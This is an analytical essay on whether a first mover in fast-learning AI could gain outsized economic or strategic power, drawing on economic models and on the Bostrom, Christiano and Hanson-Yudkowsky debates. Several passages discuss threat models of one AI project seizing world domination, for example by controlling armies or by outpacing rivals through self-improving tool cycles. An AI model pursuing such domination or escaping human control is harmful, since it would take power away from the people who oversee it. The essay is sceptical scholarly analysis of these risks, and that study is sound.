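# Whether the first mover in fast-learning AI would gain outsized economic power

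## The question, and how large a lead would have to be

A first mover is the project, company or country that reaches a new capability before its rivals. Economists have long studied what being first is worth in ordinary industries. Artificial intelligence is unusual because the new capability may be a faster way of learning, which could help a system acquire many other capabilities. Knowledge absorption means taking in existing knowledge or skills and becoming able to use them, and the absorption rate is the speed at which this happens. A person absorbs tax law over several years. If one project had a machine that could do it in a week, would that project come to hold a large part of the world economy, or would rivals copy the machine, undercut it or catch up first?

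The argument for a large share is that the project could use the income from each occupation its machine learns to fund the next. The machine learns bookkeeping, and the project sells that service at a lower price than human bookkeepers or rival projects can. It spends the proceeds on more computers and research, then moves on to contract drafting, circuit design and other occupations. If nobody catches up in the meantime, the project ends up with a large share of world output.

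Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, estimated the work of the world's "knowledge workers" in 2025 at $40 trillion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), puts total world output for that year at $118.2 trillion, so knowledge work would make up about a third of the total.

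The argument depends on four steps, any of which can fail. The project needs a lead in learning, and it has to turn that into a lead in production, keep the gains, and reinvest them before others catch up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single AI project might pull far enough ahead of all others to get its way on a global scale. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Brundage's review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, doubted this because he saw intelligence as only a name for doing many mental tasks well with many good mental modules. That leaves no one place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the world. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, added that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of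 its improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace.

A lead in production requires computers as well as skill. An AI that has mastered bookkeeping still needs enough of them to keep the books of a million firms. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also pays significantly more for computing under short-term deals than under multi-year ones. A company with fast-learning AI but few computers of its own has to get them from a seller, who takes part of the gains.

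Keeping the gains may be even harder. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by copying, purchase, hiring, theft or independent discovery. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage of Katja Grace's post, pointed out that new technologies usually diffuse through the whole world, and that the inventor often starts the process on purpose. A technology is more useful the more widely it is used, so a small group gains more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it to themselves. Grace gave the example that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to try to seize power alone, even if that had looked promising.

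Low prices also give gains away. Suppose a project did all of that $40 trillion of knowledge work for a tenth of the present price. It would take in $4 trillion, roughly 3% of world output, and its customers would save the other $36 trillion. (Cheaper work would bring in more orders, so the true figure would be higher, but the customers would still do very well.)

Lead time is how long the first mover has the capability before a rival matches it. Katja Grace summarises Bostrom as saying that leading technology projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The value of such a lead depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom therefore thought a project that started only slightly behind might still be far inferior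 when the leader finished. The first mover could also reinvest to extend its lead, but this works only if money buys progress, and Brundage notes that Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its later rate of improvement. Economic theory alone doesn't settle whether a lead would grow, since in some models size leads to further growth and in others followers catch up.

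### Profits, a share of output, and power

A first mover could easily gain high profits, a large share of world output, or power over others without gaining the other two. People who argue about first movers often conflate these outcomes.

A company can be very profitable and still be a tiny part of the world economy, or it can have large sales and no profit. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion. Anthropic took in more, $17 billion, and had an operating loss of $567 million.

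Even if a technology accounts for a large share of world output, whoever built it doesn't necessarily command anyone. Katja Grace observed that the copies of one AI program could together outproduce the rest of humanity without making anybody a ruler, because different parties might control different copies. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies.

A group may not need a large share of output to gain power over others. A participant in Grace's reading group gave the example of the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that many local allies had joined the Spaniards and that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquests. The example shows that a small force can topple a much larger society, but it is weak evidence that better technology is enough. The same participant also raised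 the atomic bomb. Grace replied that the United States might conceivably have used it to dominate the world, but that the small group of people who built it would have found that hard.

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The definition sets no threshold for income or output, so a fairly poor project could in principle meet it while a rich one did not.

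An economic lead and a military lead could also arrive at different times. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on advanced AI, *Situational Awareness*, describes growth rates rising into the tens of percent a year, so that within at most a decade the leaders' economies would far outstrip those of the countries behind. Aschenbrenner expected a decisive military edge sooner, within years, and without godlike advances. He was writing about states, which already have armies, whereas a company would have to acquire one or persuade a government to lend it one.

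### The arithmetic of scale

In his passage in Katja Grace's post, Christiano gives a rough estimate of how large an advantage a small project would need. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for the group's size. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

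His remarks in the comments suggest the figure was, if anything, generous to the team. Even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

The sum is easy to check. Let B be the team's budget, k the factor by which its productivity rises, and W the output of everyone else. If a dollar of budget yields a dollar of output at the start, and the rest of the world stands still, then

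share of total output = kB / (kB + W).

The IMF gives average world output for 2008 to 2017 as $73.8 trillion. With B at $1 billion and k at 10,000, the team produces $10 trillion, which is 12% of the new world total. With k at 1,000, it produces $1 trillion, or 1.3%. For the team to match the rest of the world's output, k would have to equal W/B, about 74,000.

The leading AI companies are no longer billion-dollar teams. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, though ABC News gives its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.2 billion. Christiano's billion was a budget, so spending is the closer comparison, but it gives a similar figure. Nolan puts operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, or $70 billion at an annual rate. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts the world economy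 at just over $128 trillion in 2026, using the IMF's October forecasts.

| Rise in productivity | Share for a $1 billion team, average world economy of 2008–17 | Share for a $68 billion company, world economy of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100-fold | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.3% | 35% |
| 10,000-fold | 12% | 84% |
| Rise needed to match everyone else | about 74,000-fold | about 1,900-fold |

So the required multiple has fallen by a factor of nearly forty, from about sixteen doublings for the billion-dollar team to about eleven for the 2026 company. This weakens the objection that any AI project is too small to matter, but Anthropic is still a long way from parity, with sales running at about 0.05% of world output. In April the IMF projected world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, and by October it had raised that projection by an amount about 25 times Anthropic's annual revenue.

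The table is too favorable to the company in several ways. It values all the extra output at today's prices, but the price of software code or legal drafting would collapse if anyone tried to sell a thousand times as much. A project could avoid this only by spreading into many kinds of work, which is why in the argument it moves from occupation to occupation. The table also ignores diffusion, because it holds the rest of the world constant. Finally, it converts foreign output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels between countries, the IMF's April projection for 2026 was $222.8 trillion, which raises the multiple needed to about 3,300.

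The larger problem is that revenue is not the same as output. World output is the sum of value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms and uses up. Without that subtraction, the flour in a loaf of bread would be counted twice. According to Mint, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If most of that spending went to suppliers, and if it has stayed at the same share of revenue since, the company's own contribution is nearer $30 billion a year than $68 billion, and the multiple needed to match world output goes back above 4,000.

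Revenue can also understate what a technology does. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and customers got the same work for less. Revenue is a poor gauge of a secretive project, because a project that kept its best tools for itself would record no sales from them. A commenter in Katja Grace's group, diegocaleiro, compared this to a man who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds one only for himself, so his improvement doesn't show up in the local economy.

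Market value measures something different. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November. That is what investors would pay today for a claim on all its future profits, whereas world output is what everyone produces in a single year, so the ratio of the two, 1.6%, means very little.

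### Two replies to the sum

Diegocaleiro objected that Christiano had set the bar too high. He argued that a project doesn't need half of the world's output to dominate the world, because controlling a small but critical part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. He added that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could eventually take most of what others produce.

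In Christiano's example, a billion-dollar team needed a 1,000-fold increase to reach $1 trillion a year; a company at $68 billion would now need only a 15-fold increase. But that revenue would not by itself give the company military power, and Christiano's answer to the theft scenario applies here too. War takes large investments in personnel and equipment, and from the outside AI looked to him better suited to productive work. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start robbing the world without serious repercussions. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

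Christiano himself gave the other reply, which is that shares of the world's wealth depend on prices, and prices can change abruptly. If the capacity to do AI research went from a minor asset to the most valuable thing there is, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The value of its holding would still have to rise about 90,000-fold relative to everything else, but the rise would come from prices rather than productivity, so the company wouldn't need to produce anything extra.

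The first mover must hold the asset when the price jumps, and everyone else must have failed to foresee the jump. Christiano wrote that it wouldn't matter much if the change were slow, and he thought a fast, unanticipated change was not too likely. Such a surprise looks less likely in 2026 than it did in 2014. Investors value Anthropic at $2 trillion, about 29 times its annual revenue, and The Korea Times lists Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of its shares. The owners of the chips and data centres have therefore already bought into the company whose value might one day dwarf that of everything else. Still, $2 trillion is far below the price of 90% of the world, so if that outcome is coming, investors have not priced it in.

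## How economists model a race that one competitor wins

Some economic models explain how one seller comes to serve nearly everyone, while others explain how much that seller can charge or how quickly rivals catch up. To gain outsized power, a first mover in fast-learning AI would have to win most of the market, charge high prices, and keep rivals from catching up quickly.

### How one seller comes to serve everyone

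In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage in quality or timing brings most of the sales. The standard account comes from Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* recounts that Rosen noticed top performers in many professions earn far more than the second rank, even though most customers can barely tell the two apart.

His explanation was that cheap copying removes the limit on how many people one performer can serve. Living Economics, a teaching website, gives the example of an author who tells a publisher a story once, which the publisher can then print as often as it likes. Customers also prefer the better version, and having many mediocre ones doesn't make up for it.

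Suppose a tutor can teach 20 pupils at a time. When the best tutor is full, the twenty-first pupil goes to the second best, who earns nearly as much. Now suppose both tutors record their lessons and offer them as a $10 course to the same 100,000 pupils. Everyone buys the slightly better course, so one tutor earns $1 million and the other earns nothing, even though the gap in teaching quality is the same as before.

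Television provides a real-world test, because stations opened in different places at different times. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* found that when a local station launched, pay rose most for the highest-paid entertainers, while lower-paid ones were worse off.

The superstar effect is weaker for AI than for television as long as computing is scarce. A television station can serve one more viewer at no extra cost. Copying a trained AI model also costs almost nothing, but every copy needs computers to run on. If the company with the best AI runs short of computers, its next customer goes to the second-best system.

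Rosen believed that stars are at least somewhat more talented than everyone else. Adler (2005) disagreed in *Stardom and Talent*. He argued that people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it, so a performer who happens to gain a few more fans early can attract the rest without being more talented.

W. Brian Arthur showed how luck of this kind can decide a whole market. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. This is an example of increasing returns, where a larger producer or user base lowers cost or raises quality, which leads to further growth.

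Suppose two AI systems, A and B, launch together. Half of all customers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each earlier customer adds 0.1 to the value of the system they chose. At first everyone follows their own taste. If A gets more than 20 customers ahead, its added value outweighs the difference in taste, so even customers who would naturally prefer B choose A, and A gets every new customer from then on.

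Until A or B leads by 21 customers and wins, A's lead rises and falls at random, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. One side eventually wins, after about 440 customers on average. If the two start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A launched earlier and already has 10 customers when B arrives, A's chance rises to 74%, and with a head start of 21 it has already won. Being first therefore helps in this model, but a modest head start still leaves a good chance of losing.

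Arthur concluded that nobody could predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that the winner need not be the better technology. Taxes and subsidies might not easily dislodge the winner either. Expectations can make the lock-in worse, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now. He had set out much of this earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), where he stressed that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual chooses rationally. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years because increasing returns seemed rare. Economists took more notice once they realised that high-tech markets work this way.

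Arthur's model is about technologies, though, and a technology may have no owner. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge becomes more useful to a railway as more connecting lines use it, so a whole region can settle on one. But the company that laid the first track can't charge everyone else for using the same width. An AI company would gain from lock-in only if it owned whatever its users found hard to leave.

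Data is one possible source of increasing returns in AI. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, argues that companies with a lot of data can keep improving their models while latecomers struggle to get started. That would be a feedback loop, but its strength depends on how much each additional user's data still improves the product, which Barr's argument doesn't measure.

### What the leader can charge

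In the tutoring example, both courses sold for $10. That can't last, because the second tutor would rather sell at $2 than not sell at all. *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, builds a theory of growth around innovation and the profits it brings. Economists call such models quality ladders. Each innovation moves the best product up a rung, and the innovator can take the whole market. But unless the leader is very far ahead, it has to keep its price low enough that customers don't go back to the product one rung below.

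Suppose two AI companies review contracts, and both spend $20 on computing per review. Customers value a review by the follower's system at $100 and one by the leader's at $110. The follower can cut its price to $20 before it loses money, which would leave the customer $80 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than $30 and makes at most $10 per review.

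| Case | Worth of follower's review | Worth of leader's review | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit | Customer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small lead | $100 | $110 | $30 | $10 | $80 |
| Both systems far better, same gap | $1,000 | $1,010 | $30 | $10 | $980 |
| Only the leader far better | $100 | $1,010 | $930 | $910 | $80 |
| Follower has caught up | $1,010 | $1,010 | $20 | $0 | $990 |

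The leader's system becomes about nine times as valuable between the top two rows, but the leader's profit stays the same because it depends on the gap between the leader and the next best seller. A company could have an AI that does the work of a thousand lawyers and earn very little from it if a rival had one that did the work of 990.

(The table assumes that all customers are alike and that both companies pay the same for computing. A leader with cheaper computers could keep that difference as well.)

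In the simplest quality-ladder models, a newcomer can move straight into the lead, so leaders come and go. Aghion and several co-authors later developed versions in which a follower has to match the leader before overtaking it. This changes who has the most reason to invest. Two companies that are level earn nothing in the example above, so both will work hard for the step that brings $10 a review. In one version, published in 2005, the leader's older methods leak to the follower, so the leader can never be more than one step ahead. A further step would add nothing to the leader's profit, so it stops trying to improve. The argument that a first mover would keep reinvesting to extend its lead therefore depends on how well it can keep its methods to itself.

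In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that producers in American business outside farming captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from new technology between 1948 and 2001. The 2004 version of the paper put the figure at about 2%. Consumers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

The alchemist in the title of Nordhaus's paper can turn lead into gold and expects to be rich, but he forgets that gold will be cheap once people can make it from lead. Nordhaus thought investors had made this mistake with technology stocks in the 1990s.

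If AI did all of the world's $40 trillion of knowledge work for almost nothing, and its makers kept the same 2% of the value, they would make about $800 billion a year in profit, which is enormous but only about 0.6% of world output. One company might keep far more than 2%, since that figure is an average that includes innovations rivals could easily copy, but keeping half, for example, would be very unusual.

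### How far behind a follower settles

Since profit depends on the gap, it matters how large a gap a leader can hold. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They assumed that a follower improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy.

Let T be the leader's level of technology, which grows at rate g, and let A be the follower's. The follower closes the gap at rate c, its absorption rate:

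dA/dt = c(T − A)

Write x for the follower's level as a share of the leader's, A/T. Copying raises x, while the leader's own progress lowers it:

dx/dt = c(1 − x) − gx

The two effects balance when x = c/(c + g). A follower that starts above or below that share moves towards it. Once there, it grows at the same rate as the leader, so it stays the same proportion behind.

With c at 0.4 a year, a follower would close about a third of the gap in a year if the leader stood still. If the leader grows at g = 0.1, or roughly 10% a year, the follower settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80% of the frontier. If g = 1, the leader's technology becomes 2.7 times as good every year, and the follower settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29% of the frontier.

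| Frontier growth g | Absorption rate c | Follower's share of the frontier | Leader's advantage | Follower's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% | 1.25 times | 27 months |
| 1 | 0.4 | 29% | 3.5 times | 15 months |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 1.25 times | under 3 months |

The last column shows how many months ago the leader had the follower's current level of technology. In the faster race, the follower is only 15 months behind instead of 27, but its technology is much worse relative to the leader's than in the slower race.

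The size of a leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of its growth rate to the rate at which followers absorb its advances. If AI makes the leader grow ten times faster and its followers copy ten times faster, a 1.25-fold advantage stays the same. The leader can pull away without limit only if its growth rate keeps rising faster than its followers' absorption rate, which might happen with superexponential growth (growth whose percentage rate rises as the economy grows).

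Rivals don't all absorb knowledge at the same rate. Nelson and Phelps thought the rate depended on education. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal applied a similar idea to companies, defining absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company's own research both produces new ideas and makes the company better at using other people's. Another AI laboratory could probably use a leaked training method quickly, while an insurance company might not know how to use it. The first mover could therefore have a small lead over its closest competitors even while it had a huge lead over everyone else.

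Large productivity gaps also persist in ordinary industries. Barr cites Chad Syverson's finding that, within narrowly defined manufacturing industries, producers at the 90th percentile are 1.92 times as productive as those at the 10th. The less productive ones therefore operate at about 52% of the level of the more productive, even where the techniques aren't especially secret. Some of them are going out of business, so the 52% figure doesn't show where a determined follower would settle, but copying a better producer is clearly harder than knowing that it does better.

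### Why a single giant firm might appear

Even a leader with better technology has to organise a huge amount of work. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask how large firms would become if AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, did much of that work. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that their results come from a theoretical model and are not forecasts.

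Economists start with an old puzzle about why one giant company doesn't employ everybody. Larger firms benefit from dividing work more finely. But twenty people building a software product spend more time in meetings than two people, they lose information when they hand work over, and subteams start to pursue their own goals. As a firm grows, these problems eventually outweigh the benefits.

Imas and colleagues separate competence, which is skill at the work itself, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. More competence raises output at every size of firm without changing the best size. Better coordination makes the best size larger. In their worked example, with y standing for average coordination and m for the number of workers at which output per worker is highest,

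m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

They give human coders and writers a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.9 it has about 16, at 0.99 it has 174, and at 0.999 it has 1,749. Once coordination passes 1 there is no best size, because each additional agent raises the output of the others by more than it costs in lost attention. The authors call such agents supercooperative. (They chose the 1.75 for illustration, but the threshold at 1 doesn't depend on it.)

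They think AI might pass this threshold even though people cannot. Human attention is limited, much of what people know is hard to put into words, and employees have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model could pass on their complete working state instead of a summary that loses detail, and could all pursue the same objective.

The structure of an industry changes abruptly at the threshold. Below it, a growing market fills up with more and more small firms, and each one's share of sales shrinks towards zero. Above it, one firm produces almost all the output in a large enough market. If output rises with the number of agents to the power of 1.25, for example, ten times the output takes only 6.3 times as many agents, so one large firm can undercut ten smaller ones. The proof of this jump applies to the limit in which the market grows without bound. In a small market, buyers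 may have all they want before any firm gets very large, and human firms can survive.

AI could first make firms smaller, measured by the number of people and AI copies they use, because a human manager with competent agents needs fewer colleagues. The giant firm appears once coordination crosses the threshold. As coordination improves further, that firm needs fewer copies to produce everything its customers will buy, so its workforce can shrink even as its output rises. This shrinking does not mean that rivals are returning.

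The model's most important assumptions for a first mover are about who has the AI and who can enter the market. Every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, in any quantity. Active firms break even, and an outsider may offer to replace the entire industry if that would leave every worker and customer at least as well off. The giant firm therefore has nearly all the sales but makes no profit. If it charged more than its costs, someone else would rent the same AI and take its place.

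In this model, the technology favours giant firms, but no firm gets it early. A project that was the only one with supercooperative agents would be in a much stronger position. Its size would lower its costs, and, as on the quality ladder, it could raise its price until customers turned to the next cheapest producer. How long this lasted would depend on how soon rivals had agents that coordinated equally well.

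AI agents don't seem close to the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord in which the exponent for teams of agents is between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only 39% to 60%. They add that these estimates probably understate the value of a team because they ignore the time saved when agents work in parallel. They also cite a September 2026 interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. Even above the threshold, Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to hinder the rise of a single giant firm.

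### What has happened to large firms so far

David Autor and four co-authors studied concentration in the American economy in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). According to Barr's summary, sales were concentrating in the most productive firms, which could serve large markets with relatively few workers. The industries that concentrated most had the largest falls in labour's share of income, the fastest productivity growth and the highest markups of price over cost.

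This is roughly what Rosen's mechanism would produce if it applied to companies as well as performers. The markups suggest that the winners kept some of the gain, unlike the giant firm that breaks even. But high markups could also come from weak competition, so the pattern doesn't prove that efficiency was the whole cause.

Later research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter (2021), *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found that concentration had fallen in local markets while it rose nationally. When a big chain opens a shop in a new town, its share of national sales grows and the town gains another place to buy. A leader's national share can therefore rise without leaving its customers fewer choices.

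The evidence on AI itself is mixed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes a 2024 study by Tania Babina and co-authors that linked investment in AI to higher sales, employment and market value, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. These are associations, and larger firms may be better placed to invest in AI. Imas and colleagues cite work by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable young companies. This fits Imas and colleagues' account of AI that has become more competent without becoming much better at coordinating, but a company with few employees can still have large sales.

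### Races in which the prize is an assumption

Rosen, Arthur, and Imas and colleagues all derive a dominant seller or technology from more basic conditions, such as cheap copying or the way output grows with the size of a firm. Models of technology races often instead assume a prize for whoever finishes first, and are used to predict how competitors will behave. Such a model can show that companies or countries would rush, but it can't be evidence that the prize exists.

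Even a real prize may not leave the winner much better off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reviews earlier race models in which each firm tries to act slightly before its rival, which pushes entry earlier and earlier until leading is worth no more than following. Tan notes that great uncertainty can instead lead both firms to wait and see whether the technology works.

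Tan applies this kind of model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. He assumes that the race is strictly winner-takes-all, with a payoff of about zero for the second mover, and that a failed AGI would harm winner and loser alike. His main finding is that under some conditions, which he calls the suicide region, rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

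In a simplified version, the winner's prize is 100, building the system costs 30, and the shared risk of catastrophe is an expected loss of 200 for each side. If a competitor believes its rival will go ahead anyway, going first gives it 100 − 30 − 200 = −130, compared with −200 for coming second. It therefore races, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built anything. Raising the expected loss to 2,000 would not change its choice, because it bears that loss either way and both results would fall by 1,800.

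The second mover's payoff does not drop out. If it received 40 of the 100, going first would give 60 − 30 − 200 = −170 and coming second would give −160, so neither side would want to go first. Tan accepts this point, and one of his proposals is to make the winner share the prize. (He also proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment.)

Tan puts the second mover's payoff near zero because, he argues, AGI would make cognitive work almost free, improve itself, and give its owner dominance in military and other fields. Almost free cognitive work doesn't by itself produce a large prize. In the contract example, the follower earns nothing, as Tan assumes, but the leader makes only $10 a review as long as its lead is small, and the customers get most of the benefit. If the competitors are countries, many of those customers may live in the country that came second.

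Self-improvement could create a large prize if it made the frontier advance much faster than rivals could absorb what the leader knew. Military dominance could also create one, for reasons that have little to do with prices. Both are claims about how large the lead would be and how long it would last, and Tan's model starts from them.

How much the winner stands to gain also affects whether competitors can agree to hold back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two sides choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. Mutual restraint can be stable in this model if the harm from a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with its makers', exceeds the first mover's advantage. A competitor that overestimates what it would gain by being first could therefore start a race that both sides had good reason to avoid.

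## A company that keeps its improving tools to itself: UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Tan's race model starts with a winner that already has a huge lead. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that one project could improve intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, asked how a company might build such a lead out of ordinary tools. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought a single AI might suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their exchange from the blog Overcoming Bias.

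Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool Corp, asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars improving them. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It would start to compete in most industries only when its costs were low enough to dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

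Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to be at least as big as farming, and preferably bigger. He would also have distrusted an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act like an ordinary company.

### How tools improve one another

In Hanson's terms, tool A aids tool B if people use A when they improve B. If B also aids C, and C aids A, the three form a cycle. For example, chip-design software helps engineers make faster chips. Faster chips let programmers test their code more quickly and use the time saved to write better chip-design software, so each round of the cycle starts with better tools than the last.

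Progress is especially quick when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot. Hanson called such a burst a storm of mutual improvement. He thought most storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky used k, a number from nuclear physics, to describe whether a series of tool improvements fades or keeps going. In a reactor, each splitting atom causes, on average, k more atoms to split. For tools, k can stand for the size of each improvement relative to the one before.

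Suppose the first trip around the cycle makes a company's tools 10% better. If k is 0.5, the next trip adds 5%, then 2.5%, and the tools end up a little over 20% better than at the start. If k is 1, every trip adds 10% and the tools improve exponentially. If k is 1.1, the gains are 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, which is superexponential growth as long as the trips don't get slower.

When k is near 1, a tiny change in it has a very large effect. The physicists who ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off. Enrico Fermi, who led them, could calculate in advance when k would pass 1. Nobody can make that calculation for a set of tools, because discoveries differ and, as Yudkowsky noted, it is hard to find a common unit for counting them.

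### Engelbart's laboratory

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. His definition of the goal begins with "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in slides by Nielsen, 2015). He wanted a whole way of working that combined human hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation and electronic aids.

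Engelbart's team spent years building such tools. In 1968, as Hanson recounts on Overcoming Bias, the team demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience saw the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext (text with links, as on the web).

Hanson told the rest of the story in Overcoming Bias' *Friendly Teams*. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools did not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. (Engelbart had never suggested that his team might take over the world, though he did think it could go far.)

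Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. If he is right, UberTool's secrecy would hold it back, because a company that sells almost nothing has few outside users to find faults and suggest changes.

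One failure is weak evidence for this, though. Suppose one theory gives a team like Engelbart's a 1% chance of taking over the world and another gives it a 10% chance. Under either theory, the team would probably fail. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should favour the more sceptical one by only 52% to 48% after seeing one failure. Even after ten independent failures, the figures would be 72% and 28%.

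Engelbart's team may also have failed for more ordinary reasons. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought business sense was the team's weak point, and noted that Engelbart expected people to give up the standard keyboard for a one-handed one. The team also didn't follow UberTool's plan, since it showed its best ideas to a thousand potential competitors. We therefore can't infer from its history what would have happened to a well-funded team that kept its tools secret.

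The more useful evidence is that the tools did little to speed up the team's own work. This is Hanson's judgement rather than a measurement, but a strong cycle of tools improving tools should have been obvious inside the laboratory long before it affected the world economy.

Suppose that outside programmers doubled their productivity every ten years, and the team's programmers doubled theirs every two. After a decade, each team member would be 16 times as productive as an outsider, so 50 people could do the work of 800. That would have been a spectacular success for a laboratory. But to match an outside world with a thousand times as many programmers, the team would have had to keep up this pace for about 25 years without anyone copying its methods.

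Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that Engelbart was right that computers would improve one another and become very powerful, but that most of the innovations came from other people. On this view, the cycle worked across society as a whole, and no single team got far ahead.

### Why Yudkowsky also expected the plan to fail

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have carried out UberTool's plan. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he argued that people using Engelbart's tools still had to do the hardest mental work themselves. A word processor saves a writer from retyping a page, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten the share of a writer's effort spent struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% would really be 2%.

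Even a large gain in productivity might lead only to ever smaller ones. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost that led to another 10% and then another 1%. Together these would make a team about 67% more productive, far too little to beat a world with a thousand times as many brains.

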